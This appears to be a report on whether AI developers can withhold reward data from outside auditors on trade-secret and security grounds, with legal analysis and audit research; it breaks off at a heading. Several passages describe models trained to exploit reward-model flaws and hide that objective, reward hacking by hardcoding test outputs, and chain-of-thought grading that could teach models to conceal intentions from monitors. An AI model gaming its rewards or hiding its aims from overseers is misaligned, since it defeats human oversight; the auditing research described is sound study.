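# Security and trade-secret objections to showing reward data to outside auditors

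## What reward data is and why outside auditors ask to see it

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two stages. In pre-training, a model processes a very large amount of text and learns to predict how each passage continues. The resulting model writes fluently but has no consistent way of answering questions. In post-training, the company shapes how the model answers, usually by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers and then using reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model answers a prompt, something scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. After many rounds, the model's tone, caution and coding habits all depend on whatever produced the scores.

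Reward data is the material that determines the scores a model receives in training: reward models, grader prompts, rubrics, preference datasets and the scoring code of training environments. Outside auditors are people or organizations who do not work for the developer and who examine its models, data or practices to report a judgement. They ask for reward data because it shows what the developer actually rewarded, which may differ from what it meant to reward.

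### The kinds of reward data

Suppose a company is training a health chatbot, and in one training prompt a user asks what to do about a headache that has lasted three days. The examples that follow are invented.

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more answers and a record of which one a person or a model preferred. For the headache prompt, answer A recommends rest, water and a common painkiller, and adds that a headache that lasts this long is a reason to see a doctor. Answer B gives the same advice in a warmer tone but leaves out the doctor. The recorded preference is B. The entries are valuable mainly in bulk. A set of 100,000 entries of 300 words each is 30 million words, about a year of full-time reading.

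A reward model is a neural network that developers train, usually on a preference dataset, to score answers. In the standard method the network assigns each answer a number r, and the training fits those numbers to the recorded choices through the formula

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A)).

If answer A scores 0.4 and answer B scores 2.1, the predicted chance that a person prefers B is about 85%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. Once trained, the network can score any number of new answers without a human judge. Its 7 billion parameters fill 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. Nobody can find a bias by reading the parameters, so an auditor has to run the network on test answers.

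A grader prompt is a set of written instructions for a language model that scores another model's answers. It can be very short:

1. You will receive a health question and an answer to it.
2. Score the answer from 0 to 10.
3. Start from 5.
4. Add 3 if the advice is medically correct.
5. Add 1 if it is easy to follow.
6. Add 1 if the tone is friendly.
7. Subtract 3 if any claim is dangerous.
8. Subtract 2 if the answer sends the user elsewhere instead of helping.
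9. Ignore the length of the answer.
10. Reply with the score alone.

Line 8 is meant to discourage evasive answers, but a grader that applies it literally also takes two points from every answer that recommends a doctor.

A rubric is a list of explicit criteria, often with points, that a person or a model uses to score an answer. For the headache prompt, it might award 3 points for asking about fever or a stiff neck, 2 for a correct painkiller dose and 1 for saying when to seek help. A rubric is only a few lines long, but a developer who writes one for each of several thousand prompts ends up with a dataset.

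Scoring code does the same job where a program can check the result. In a coding exercise, it might run ten tests and award 1 if all pass and 0 otherwise. This code is only a few lines long, but it too can be flawed, since a program that recognises the ten test inputs and prints the expected outputs earns full marks without solving the exercise.

### What tests of the finished model can miss

An auditor who reads line 8 of the grader prompt can spot the problem in a minute. With access only to the finished chatbot, the auditor has to think of asking about symptoms, notice that no answer mentions a doctor, and then work out whether the cause is a policy, an accident or a gap in medical knowledge. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that a language model has too many possible inputs to cover, so testers have to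 guess which ones matter, and that such testing has proved unreliable at finding backdoors and jailbreaks (inputs that make a model ignore its safety training).

A single flawed weight in a reward can also do harm for years before anyone traces it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes how, around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's News Feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and a whistleblower made it public in 2021.

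Cen and Alur nonetheless rank questioning the trained model first. They argue that the same training data or procedure can produce many different models, so nobody can deduce a model's behaviour from how its developer trained it, whereas an answer an auditor gets from the model is certainly that model's answer. That is a good reason to keep testing, but it doesn't make testing a substitute for reward data, and Cen and Alur accept that query access gives no insight into developers' intentions or practices. An auditor who reads line 8 knows to ask whether the chatbot stopped recommending doctors, but still has to test the model to find out.

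### Anthropic's auditing game

The most direct experimental evidence comes from a game that Anthropic ran in 2025. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes how a "red team" gave a version of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku a secret defect and asked four other teams to find it.

The red team started from a list of 52 invented flaws in reward models. According to the list, reward models give higher marks to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it does not belong, prefer an unidiomatic style of naming variables in Python code, and mark down answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The team used a language model to write paper abstracts, company memos, chat logs and other documents that presented these flaws as fact, then continued pre-training the target model on them. Post-training rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the flaws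 but not the other five. One of the 47 was that reward models supposedly give extremely low scores to any answer that admits being influenced by reward-model errors. Learning to exploit this flaw, together with training against hostile questioning, taught the model to hide its objective.

The researchers used the five held-out flaws to check what the model had learned. During post-training the model exploited them more and more often, although it was never rewarded for doing so. It also exploited new flaws it had only just read about. When the researchers inserted a news article claiming that reward models favour code blocks, the model sometimes added a needless code block to its answer about a different article. Articles about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians, had less effect. The researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general objective of doing whatever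 it believed reward models favoured. This behaviour was much rarer in a control run without the planted documents.

Three of the four teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data. The samples included 4.5 million pre-training sequences (0.01% of them planted documents), about 70,000 fine-tuning examples and about 10,000 of the highest-scoring RL episodes. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only send the model queries. To succeed, a team had to explain why the model ended its poems with verses about the poem itself (one of the five held-out flaws), trace this to the exploitation of reward-model flaws, and list more than 90% of those flaws.

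| Team | Access | Route | Elapsed hours | Researcher-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | Interpretability tool | 1.5 | 1.5 | Found it |
| 2 | Weights and data | Interpretability tool and forced openings | 11 | 31 | Found it |
| 3 | Weights and data, no interpretability tool | Forced openings and data search | 6 | 10 | Found it |
| 4 | Queries only | None | 14+ | 70+ | Failed |

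The interpretability tool, a sparse autoencoder, splits a model's internal activity into features that a person can label. A forced opening is text the auditor writes as the start of the model's reply. Team 3, which never used the model's weights, wrote one that resembled a private note about what not to mention, and the model's continuations referred to reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for those terms but found the planted documents first by following a recurring fictional name.

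Team 4 came close to finding the cause of the model's behaviour. Asked to rate its sycophancy, the model gave itself an average of 8.5 out of 10. In Anthropic's plain-language account of the game, the model puts chocolate in a sushi recipe and explains that it adds depth of flavour. Yet the team identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found the cause. Marks and colleagues point out that the team could not rule out a simpler explanation, that Anthropic had trained each quirk in directly. Access to the training data would often have ruled this out, because the data resembled normal chat and lacked demonstrations of several quirks.

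Some features of the game limit what it proves about reward data. No team received a reward model or a grader prompt, and the closest thing was the sample of high-scoring episodes. The decisive evidence was a set of documents that stated the flaws, and Marks and colleagues concede that a real model's objective may never be written down in its training data. The four teams differed in size and skill, so the hours in the table do not measure the value of each kind of access. Team 4's task was also possible in principle, since the model would describe the Oxford study to anyone who knew to ask.

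A larger test shows that an auditor's success depends heavily on how the developer planted the objective. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret geopolitical loyalties. They planted each behaviour using either documents that described it or sample conversations that displayed it, and trained each model against confessing by one of two methods. An automated investigator questioned every model and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best extra tool. With that tool, it succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents. The tool helped only modestly on models trained on conversations, and hardly at all when those models had received the stronger training against confession.

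Marks and colleagues used documents to teach their model the knowledge that mattered, so it was probably easier to audit than a model whose habits came only from examples and scores, as in ordinary post-training. Training records would help most in that harder case. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each conversation-based model on 6,000 conversations, half of which displayed the behaviour. The investigator never saw these conversations, but a human reading them would soon have come across the behaviour.

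### From query access to access levels

Casper and colleagues distinguished four kinds of access in early 2024, when voluntary outside audits of leading models consisted mainly of queries. Black-box access lets an auditor submit inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model assigns to each word. White-box access opens the whole model, including its weights. Reward data falls under the fourth kind, outside-the-box access, which covers the code, documentation, training data, methods and internal test results surrounding the model.

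Their argument for this fourth kind is that background information helps auditors design better tests, gives them clues to likely faults and lets them trace a fault to the decision that caused it. For instance, if an unrepresentative group supplied the training judgements, an auditor knows which social biases to look for. If a developer claims to have fixed a fault, an auditor can see from the fine-tuning data what the fix consisted of.

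Two years later, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) turned such distinctions into three access levels. It tied these to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

| Level | Access to the model | Information on training data | Working days | Standard in the EU code |
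|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including versions without safety training, and the model's written reasoning | Topics included and excluded, the model's specification, domains of fine-tuning and safety training | At least 20 | Best practice |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning and word probabilities | As AL1 | At least 20 | State of the art |
| AL3 | Adds full internals | Adds a detailed breakdown of datasets and how staff curated them | More than 20 | More innovative |

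Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible today and AL3 experimental. They found no leading company that appeared to have disclosed more about training data than AL1 requires. Their lists include neither reward models nor grader prompts, because they were written for evaluations of what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack. The nearest items are the safety datasets and the prompts used to attack the model, which appear at AL3. An auditor who wants to know what a model was rewarded for could therefore receive everything listed at AL2 without seeing any scoring rules.

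### An error that published figures could not settle

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of the graders in its reinforcement learning had received the models' chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before its answer. Safety staff rely on these notes to catch bad intentions. If a grader scores them, training may teach the model to write notes that look harmless. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assesses OpenAI's account.

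OpenAI's two main reassurances were that access to the notes had no easily measured effect on the scores, and that a measure of how well the notes reveal a model's conduct stayed fairly constant. The reviewer broadly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the extra worry the error would otherwise have caused. The remaining worry depended on quantities that could not be determined from the published figures. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of the episodes in the training runs for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the notes mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of those episodes, and the grader marked down only these, it would have marked down 15 of every million training episodes (the review mistakenly gives a figure ten times higher). Neither of OpenAI's measurements would detect so rare an effect, but over a long enough training run the model might learn to leave such remarks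 out.

Whether the run was long enough depends on its scale, which OpenAI withheld as commercially sensitive. Redwood Research called the scale the most important fact missing from the account. The reviewer guessed that the run used ten trillion tokens (word fragments) in total. If so, even a small fraction of them could exceed the amounts in most published experiments on the question. OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's main questions before publication, but the reviewer still considered the evidence "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who assumes the company reports selectively.

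An auditor with reward data could settle some of this. Given the grader prompt and a sample of scored episodes, the auditor could run the grader with and without the notes and compare the scores, which is close to a measurement that the reviewer asked OpenAI to publish. The auditor still would not know the scale of the training run, which is in the training records but not the reward data.

### The three objections

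Many developers hesitate to grant deep access because of security concerns, as *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) observes. Applied to reward data, these concerns amount to three objections.

One objection is that reward data is a trade secret, information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Cen and Alur, who favour audits, call the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product. A rival who reads a finished grader prompt benefits from the developer's many failed versions without having to repeat them. Charnock and colleagues note that auditors who work for several developers could pass on what they have learned without meaning to. Controls on copying do little to protect ten lines that a visitor can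 memorise. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation that has proposed outside inspection of training data, acknowledges this difficulty by treating such concentrated secrets separately from data that is valuable only in bulk.

The second objection is that leaked reward data would help a competitor copy the system. The competitor could train its own reward model on a leaked preference dataset, or use a leaked reward model to score as many of its own answers as it wanted. Either would spare it much of the human judgement that post-training requires. Cen and Alur describe a sliding scale on which each stronger form of access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. Access to reward data is well toward the stronger end of that scale.

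The third is evasion, which would harm the public as well as the company. A refusal rubric describes the requests the developer wants the model to decline, so it also shows roughly where the limits lie. The attack prompts in a safety dataset show which attacks the developer has already considered. Charnock and colleagues accept that leaked details of this kind could help adversaries build better attacks, and a secrecy agreement gives no remedy against a stranger who reads the leak. Later models might also exploit a leak, because grader criteria posted online can enter their pre-training data. In Anthropic's auditing game, a model that had been trained on documents about reward-model flaws, and rewarded for exploiting some of them, went on to exploit the others unprompted.

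## Whether reward data is a trade secret, and whether an audit would end its protection

Much reward data probably qualifies as a trade secret, and it normally keeps that status when shown to an auditor who has agreed to keep it confidential. A company that refuses an audit on trade-secret grounds may therefore be right that the data is a trade secret but wrong that an audit would end its protection. Whoever decides the request has to consider the two claims separately.

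### The legal test

Unlike patents, trade secrets are not registered with any government office, so a company's claim that its grader prompts are trade secrets is only an assertion until a judge examines it.

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. California's statute is very similar.

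The European Union adopted a directive on trade secrets in the same year. It protects information that people in the relevant field do not generally know or have ready access to, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect. A collection made up entirely of public information can qualify if its "precise configuration" is secret. The directive's preamble excludes trivial information. It also treats information as valuable if its unlawful disclosure would harm the holder's business or financial interests, a somewhat wider test than the American one, which focuses on what others could gain.

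Both laws let anyone discover the same information independently, and they generally let people study a product on the market to learn how it works, although a contract can restrict such study. For example, a rival does not steal a trade secret by inferring from a chatbot's answers that its developer rewards a warm tone.

A very wide range of information can qualify as a trade secret. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, lists system prompts, training data, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work, and adds that even the fact that a developer is pursuing a particular capability could be a trade secret. He warns that companies have an incentive to claim secrecy wherever the point is arguable, since often nobody tests the claim outside court. In a later commentary, *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (2026), however,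 he notes that specific instructions, such as a recipe, are easier to claim as secrets than general descriptions, because a competitor can copy a recipe directly.

Large developers should rarely have trouble showing that they take reasonable measures to keep reward data secret. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a court filing by Elon Musk's AI company, describes confidentiality terms signed by employees, limits on dataset access by role and time, security alerts, and simulated breaches. Most disputes over reward data will therefore depend on whether its secrecy has value.

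### Applying the test to each kind of material

A reward model has the strongest claim to trade-secret protection, because nobody outside the company can work out its parameters by ordinary study and a rival could use the file immediately. The claim fails only if the company has released the model. If the company built the model from a public one, the claim covers only the changes.

A preference dataset usually qualifies as a trade secret too, because it records judgements that somebody paid for. Using public information does not rule out protection, and xAI's filing cites a federal ruling in California that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret. The claim is weaker for any part that a vendor also sold to competitors or that the developer took from an open collection.

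The case for protecting rubrics varies more. Any doctor could write the short headache rubric described earlier, so a court might well consider it trivial. A collection of several thousand rubrics, revised after trials showed which ones produced better models, has much the same claim to protection as a preference dataset.

Grader prompts are harder to judge. A short prompt can be a trade secret, but most of the ten-line health prompt is common sense, since any developer would reward correct advice and penalise dangerous claims. The numbers might be secret if the company had learned from failed runs that other weights gave worse results. Line 8, which penalises sending users elsewhere, is a mistake, and knowledge of mistakes can qualify. But a company would probably hide line 8 mainly to avoid embarrassment, and the American test does not count damage to its reputation as value that someone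 else could obtain by using the information. The directive's wider notion of harm gives the company a better argument in Europe, though it would still have to show that the prompt has commercial value because it is secret.

The bare fact that a company rewards some behaviour usually has the weakest claim to trade-secret protection. Learning that a grader marks down answers that recommend a doctor, for example, gives a rival no method, and careful users could discover the result for themselves. The claim is stronger before a product launch, since revealing that a company rewards an unreleased model for designing a particular kind of chip would disclose a business plan. But most findings that an auditor would want to publish concern the behaviour of released models, for which the claim to secrecy is weak.

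### Why a confidential audit normally leaves protection intact

A company can share a trade secret with some people without losing protection. Engineers, lawyers and suppliers all need to see confidential material, and hardly any company would have a trade secret if showing it to them ended protection. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the leading American case, the Supreme Court explained that an owner loses the right by publishing the secret or by disclosing it to people who have no obligation to keep it confidential. Showing the secret to an auditor who has already accepted that obligation does neither.

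Courts already rely on this rule when one side in a lawsuit must show its secrets to the other. xAI cites a protective order in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright suit by authors, as evidence that training data is valuable. Such an order supports the claim that the data is secret, but it also shows that a judge can let outsiders inspect secret data, under restrictions, without ending its protection.

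Some mistakes during an audit would end trade-secret protection. If a company shows an auditor its grader prompts before the auditor has signed a confidentiality agreement, the auditor is free to repeat them. If the agreement expires after two years, the company may have no claim after that. A published audit report that reproduces a rubric makes the rubric public, whatever the contract allowed. A defendant in a later case can also cite careless handling to argue that the company's protective measures were not reasonable.

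If an auditor leaks reward data, the company can sue the auditor and any competitor that used the data knowing where it came from. But if the leak makes the information generally known, it is no longer a trade secret, and the company can recover only damages. Someone who reads it on a public website with no reason to suspect a breach has done nothing wrong.

A company loses trade-secret protection only for what becomes public. Suppose an auditor publicly reports that one line of a health grader penalises referrals to a doctor. The company can no longer claim that fact as a secret, but it can still claim the points the grader assigns, the wording of the other lines and the data behind them.

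Trade-secret protection is harder to enforce when people remember the information. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's suit accusing OpenAI of poaching employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft. Companies can reasonably fear that an auditor will later join a rival, and a lawsuit may not help them. They run the same risk with their own engineers, who usually know far more than an auditor would learn.

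### Compelled disclosure: the Monsanto case

Everything so far assumes that the company agrees to the audit. If a legislature requires disclosure, a company in the United States can also invoke the Takings Clause of the Constitution, under which the government must pay when it takes private property for public use. The clause limits only governments, so a company that agrees by contract to an audit has no claim under it.

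Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had to submit health, safety and environmental data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its products. Federal law allowed the agency to consider that data when assessing other companies' applications, and to disclose some of it to the public. Monsanto argued that this took its trade secrets. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property, then considered what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data, which depended on the date of submission.

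| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law offered | Could later use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No guarantee of secrecy | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | A promise to protect data the company marked as secret | Yes, under certain conditions |
| After 30 September 1978 | Advance notice that the agency could use and disclose data | No |

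The Court did not block disclosure even for the middle period, though Hattingh describes the ruling as striking down part of the law. It held that a company could seek compensation, and that Monsanto would have no claim if arbitration had already paid it for the lost value.

The case therefore favours companies that were promised secrecy and does little for those that invested after a disclosure rule was in force. Lower courts have sometimes gone further in protecting companies. In 2002 a federal appeals court invalidated a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of tobacco products. Hattingh explains that the judges inferred an expectation of secrecy from a long legal tradition, although nobody had promised Philip Morris anything. He therefore warns that if lawmakers exempt all AI trade secrets from disclosure, companies may later cite those exemptions as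 grounds for expecting secrecy.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to train their generative AI systems. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources of the data, its size, whether the developer cleaned it and whether it includes personal information. The statute counts fine-tuning as training, so it probably covers preference datasets. Grader prompts and reward model parameters are not obviously datasets.

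xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and asked the court to suspend the law as it applied to the company. Its case starts from the claim that the sources, sizes and cleaning methods of its datasets are trade secrets. Rivals that learned the sources, it argued, would collect whatever they lacked. xAI then made two arguments under the Takings Clause.

xAI's more ambitious argument treats disclosure as outright appropriation. A trade secret is property because its owner can exclude others, xAI argued, and public disclosure ends that power completely. Its other argument uses a balancing test that weighs economic damage, the character of the government's action and the owner's reasonable expectations. On the last factor, xAI began investing in early 2023, before a legislator had introduced the bill, and the law reaches back to models released since January 2022.

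Critics replied that the law demands much less than xAI feared. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting California, said that developers need not hand over datasets, proprietary algorithms or source code. Hattingh gave the example of a developer that might have invented an efficient way of filtering data. It could disclose that it filters its data without revealing how. He also knew of no company that had ever won the outright-appropriation argument over a trade secret. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries, which makes it harder to argue that a summary at that level of detail reveals trade secrets.

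His analysis was less favourable to California on other points. The state can describe disclosure as a condition of selling in its market, but a company cannot now decline that condition for models it released in 2022. He also thought disclosure to regulators alone would plausibly serve some of the public interest.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not identified any in enough detail to separate them from general knowledge in the field. xAI's complaint conceded that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and did not allege that its own were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency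 Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of "generalizations and hypotheticals".

Someone deciding an audit request can apply the same standard. An objection to showing "our reward data" is too general. The company should be able to identify a particular grader prompt or dataset, explain what a competitor would gain from it and describe who can see it now.

xAI came closer to winning on free speech. It argued that California was forcing it to speak, and the judge saw a "distinct possibility" that this claim would succeed, which was still short of the likelihood he needed to suspend the law. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which receives less protection. He also distinguished a duty to inform the public directly from a duty to report to the government. A law that sent reward data to an auditor, with no duty to post it, would probably raise a weaker objection.

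xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges appeared sceptical at the hearing on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, Judge Danielle Forrest nonetheless pressed California's lawyer on where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The district court has paused its own proceedings, and the duty to publish remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so even a ruling against xAI would leave its constitutional claims undecided.

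A Ninth Circuit case about drug prices, *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), may matter as much. Drug companies challenged an Oregon disclosure law and lost their takings claim. Even the judge who dissented on free speech agreed on that part, because Oregon had long allowed disclosure of trade secrets in the public interest and companies could not reasonably expect absolute protection there. xAI argued that the case was different because Oregon's approach considers the public need for each disclosure, whereas California's does not. The drug companies have asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026), one question in their petition is whether firms in "highly regulated" industries automatically lack a reasonable expectation of secrecy. *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* (Moreno, 2026) reports that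 in June 2026 the justices asked the federal government whether they should hear the case.

Most of xAI's objections to AB 2013 carry less weight against a confidential audit. The company complained that it had to publish to the whole world, that it could not mark information as confidential, and that competitors would benefit most. An auditor bound to secrecy avoids all three problems. xAI also argued that reports from "outside certifiers" who test models would be more useful to consumers than lists of datasets. Although it meant tests of finished models, the company accepted that outsiders have a role in checking its products.

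A law that forced companies to admit auditors could still face a takings challenge. xAI relies on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by giving union organisers a right to enter farms. A company might argue by analogy that compulsory access to its files is a taking even if nothing leaks. But the decision generally exempts health and safety inspections that the government requires in return for a licence or permit. Audit laws that make access a condition of a licence or permit should therefore be safer than laws that simply grant a right of entry, though no court has decided this for AI.

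The European directive presents fewer obstacles because it leaves in place EU and national rules that require companies to disclose information, including trade secrets, to the public or to authorities for reasons of public interest.

### Who already sees the material

Outsiders handle much reward data before any auditor asks for it. Developers hire labelling companies, which recruit workers to write prompts, compare answers and apply rubrics. If the labelling company and its workers have all accepted a duty of confidence, the number of people involved does not defeat the developer's claim to secrecy. If some have not, the claim is already in doubt, and refusing an audit would not remove that doubt.

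In July 2025 the press found that one such vendor, Surge AI, had left a spreadsheet in a Google Drive folder open to anyone. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, the spreadsheet listed more than 120 websites that workers could use when writing prompts and answers to train Claude, including the Mayo Clinic and Bloomberg, and more than 50 they had to avoid, including Reddit and the *New York Times*. The file stayed accessible until Business Insider alerted the company. Anthropic said it had not known of the list, which the vendor had reportedly drawn up on its own. The article also reports a similar leak at Scale AI, another large labelling company.

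The list would make a poor trade secret, since any developer would guess that the Mayo Clinic is a good source on health. The banned sites probably reflect worries about licensing and copyright, so publishers considering a lawsuit may be the people most interested in them. Avoiding litigation is an understandable reason for secrecy, but it is different from protecting a competitive advantage. Anthropic's answer also weakens any claim of careful control, since a company can hardly take steps to protect instructions it does not know exist.

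A developer does not lose protection for its other secrets when one vendor is careless, because the law requires only reasonable measures, which can sometimes fail. A labeller might see a few hundred comparisons from one project, while an auditor might ask for the whole dataset, the grader prompts and the results of past training runs. A company can fairly demand stricter terms for that wider access, but it has a much weaker case for refusing to show an auditor the same comparisons that temporary workers open in a browser at home.

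Neither of these leaks came through an auditor, but this is weak evidence that auditors are safe, because companies appear to have shown them little that could leak.

### What companies publish themselves

Developers have also made some of their aims public. In 2024, OpenAI first published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Anthropic has published successive versions of a "constitution" for Claude, and when it released a new one in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. Neither company can claim that the behaviour described in these documents is secret.

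Each company still keeps secret how it turns its published aims into scores. The Model Spec does not show how many points a grader gives for honesty compared with friendliness, which examples labellers received, or which rules proved hard to train. Rivals would want these details, which are also where training can depart from the published aims.

An auditor can often report such a departure without disclosing the details. Suppose a developer has publicly promised that its chatbot will recommend professional help when a user needs it, and the auditor finds the ten-line health prompt. The report could quote the promise and state that one grader works against it. The developer would lose secrecy only in that fact, which it had little claim to protect anyway, and the prompt could stay secret.

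## Whether leaked reward data would let a rival copy the model

Leaked reward data would not give a rival a copy of the model. It could save the rival some work in post-training its own model, but usually not much, because rivals can buy, generate or download substitutes for most of the material. The main exception is a reward model that the developer built from its own unreleased language model.

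### How a rival would use each kind of material

A competitor that obtained all the reward data behind the health chatbot would still need its own pre-trained model, because reward data contains far too little text to teach a model to write or to recall medical facts.

The reward model is the easiest item for a competitor to use, and it can score answers written by any model. The competitor's model might write eight answers to each of 200,000 health questions, and the leaked reward model would score all 1.6 million. The competitor could then fine-tune its model on the highest-scoring answer to each question, or use the scores as the reward in RL.

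One number per answer carries little information, however. Distillation means training one model on the outputs or scores of another so that it acquires the other's abilities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook by Nathan Lambert, distinguishes the original form of distillation from the looser one common today. In the original form, the trainer teaches the weaker model to match the probability that the stronger model gives to every possible next word. A leaked reward model provides nothing so detailed. A competitor can use it to tell which of two answers is better, but the competitor's own model has to produce the better answer.

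A leaked reward model file, however, may also expose the language model it was built from. Developers usually make a reward model by taking an existing language model, replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score, and training the result on preferences. If they start from their own unreleased model, the file contains nearly all of that model's parameters, slightly altered. A competitor could attach a new word-predicting layer, retrain it, and have a pre-trained model without paying for the pre-training.

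With a preference dataset, the competitor must first fit a new reward model to the recorded choices, using the formula given earlier, and then carries on as before. The result may be disappointing, because preference data works best when it is "on-policy", which Lambert uses to mean that the answers come from the same family of models as the one in training. Models differ in how they answer, so a record of which of the health chatbot's answers people preferred is mostly useful for correcting that chatbot. If the competitor's model always mentions a doctor, thousands of comparisons decided by whether an answer mentions one are of little use to it. Lambert cautions that the need for on-policy data is not well documented, though published accounts of Llama 2 and early Claude models describe repeated rounds of training that are consistent with it. The mismatch would probably shrink if the competitor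 had already trained its model on the chatbot's public answers.

Any capable language model can apply a grader prompt, so a competitor could paste in the ten lines and start getting scores. But developers tune such prompts to their own training setup, and another model may apply the same instructions differently. The competitor would also copy the prompt's mistakes, so line 8 would train its chatbot to stop recommending doctors too. Rubrics work the same way, but each one applies to a single question, so the competitor would also need the questions.

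Scoring code is the reward data that transfers best to a rival's model. Tests give a program the same score whichever model wrote it, and the rival's model makes its own attempts, so the mismatch that spoils preference data does not arise. But a test is useless without its task, and some tasks also need a simulated environment, such as a fake company network for the model to work in.

Even with all of this, the competitor would need computing power. According to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, the model being trained in RL has to generate its own answers, and this uses most of the computing power. Nobody can steal those answers in advance. The competitor would also need to know which datasets to use in which order, how to filter out bad episodes, and how to tell when a model has begun to exploit its reward. Lambert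 says in *Lecture 8* that even simple preference data needs "a robust, existing post-training recipe". The companies best able to use a leak are therefore the ones that already know how to produce reward data themselves.

### Diffuse and concentrated secrets

How easily reward data could leak through an auditor depends on how much of it a thief would need. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) calls information diffuse, as with training data, if it is valuable only in bulk. It calls information concentrated if a person can pass it on in a few sentences or less, and its examples are algorithmic details, the sources of RL data and the model's architecture. Limits on copying can contain diffuse information, but an auditor cannot unlearn concentrated information, for which the standard protection is a secrecy agreement.

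Applied to the health chatbot, these definitions give the following picture.

| Material | Amount | Kind of secret |
|---|---|---|
| Preference dataset | 100,000 entries, 30 million words | Diffuse |
| Reward model | One file of 14 gigabytes | Diffuse |
| Collection of rubrics | Several thousand short lists | Diffuse |
| Scoring code with its tasks | Thousands of small programs | Diffuse |
| Grader prompt | Ten lines | Concentrated |
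| How the company made and used the data | A sentence or two | Concentrated |

Nobody can memorise a reward model, but a thief needs to copy only one file to take it, whereas a preference dataset loses value gradually as the thief gets less of it. A collection of rubrics may follow a house method that an experienced reader could learn from fifty examples. Someone who can only query a reward model may still work out part of the rubric behind it.

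The last row often matters more to a competitor than the data. For example, an auditor might learn that the company stopped paying for human comparisons of code because automatic ones worked just as well. That fact fits in one sentence and could save a competitor months of experiments.

An audit can often avoid exposing facts of this kind. Apollo Research ranks fine-tuning datasets as the least sensitive training inputs, followed by RL environments and reward models, and then by records of training episodes, because the later items take more algorithmic context to interpret. To analyse the episodes properly, an auditor has to know the RL objective, settings such as the batch size, and whether the company discards bad attempts or gives them low scores. An auditor checking only whether a grader penalises referrals to a doctor needs none of this, so the company can reasonably withhold it.

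### The RUSI taskforce's ratings

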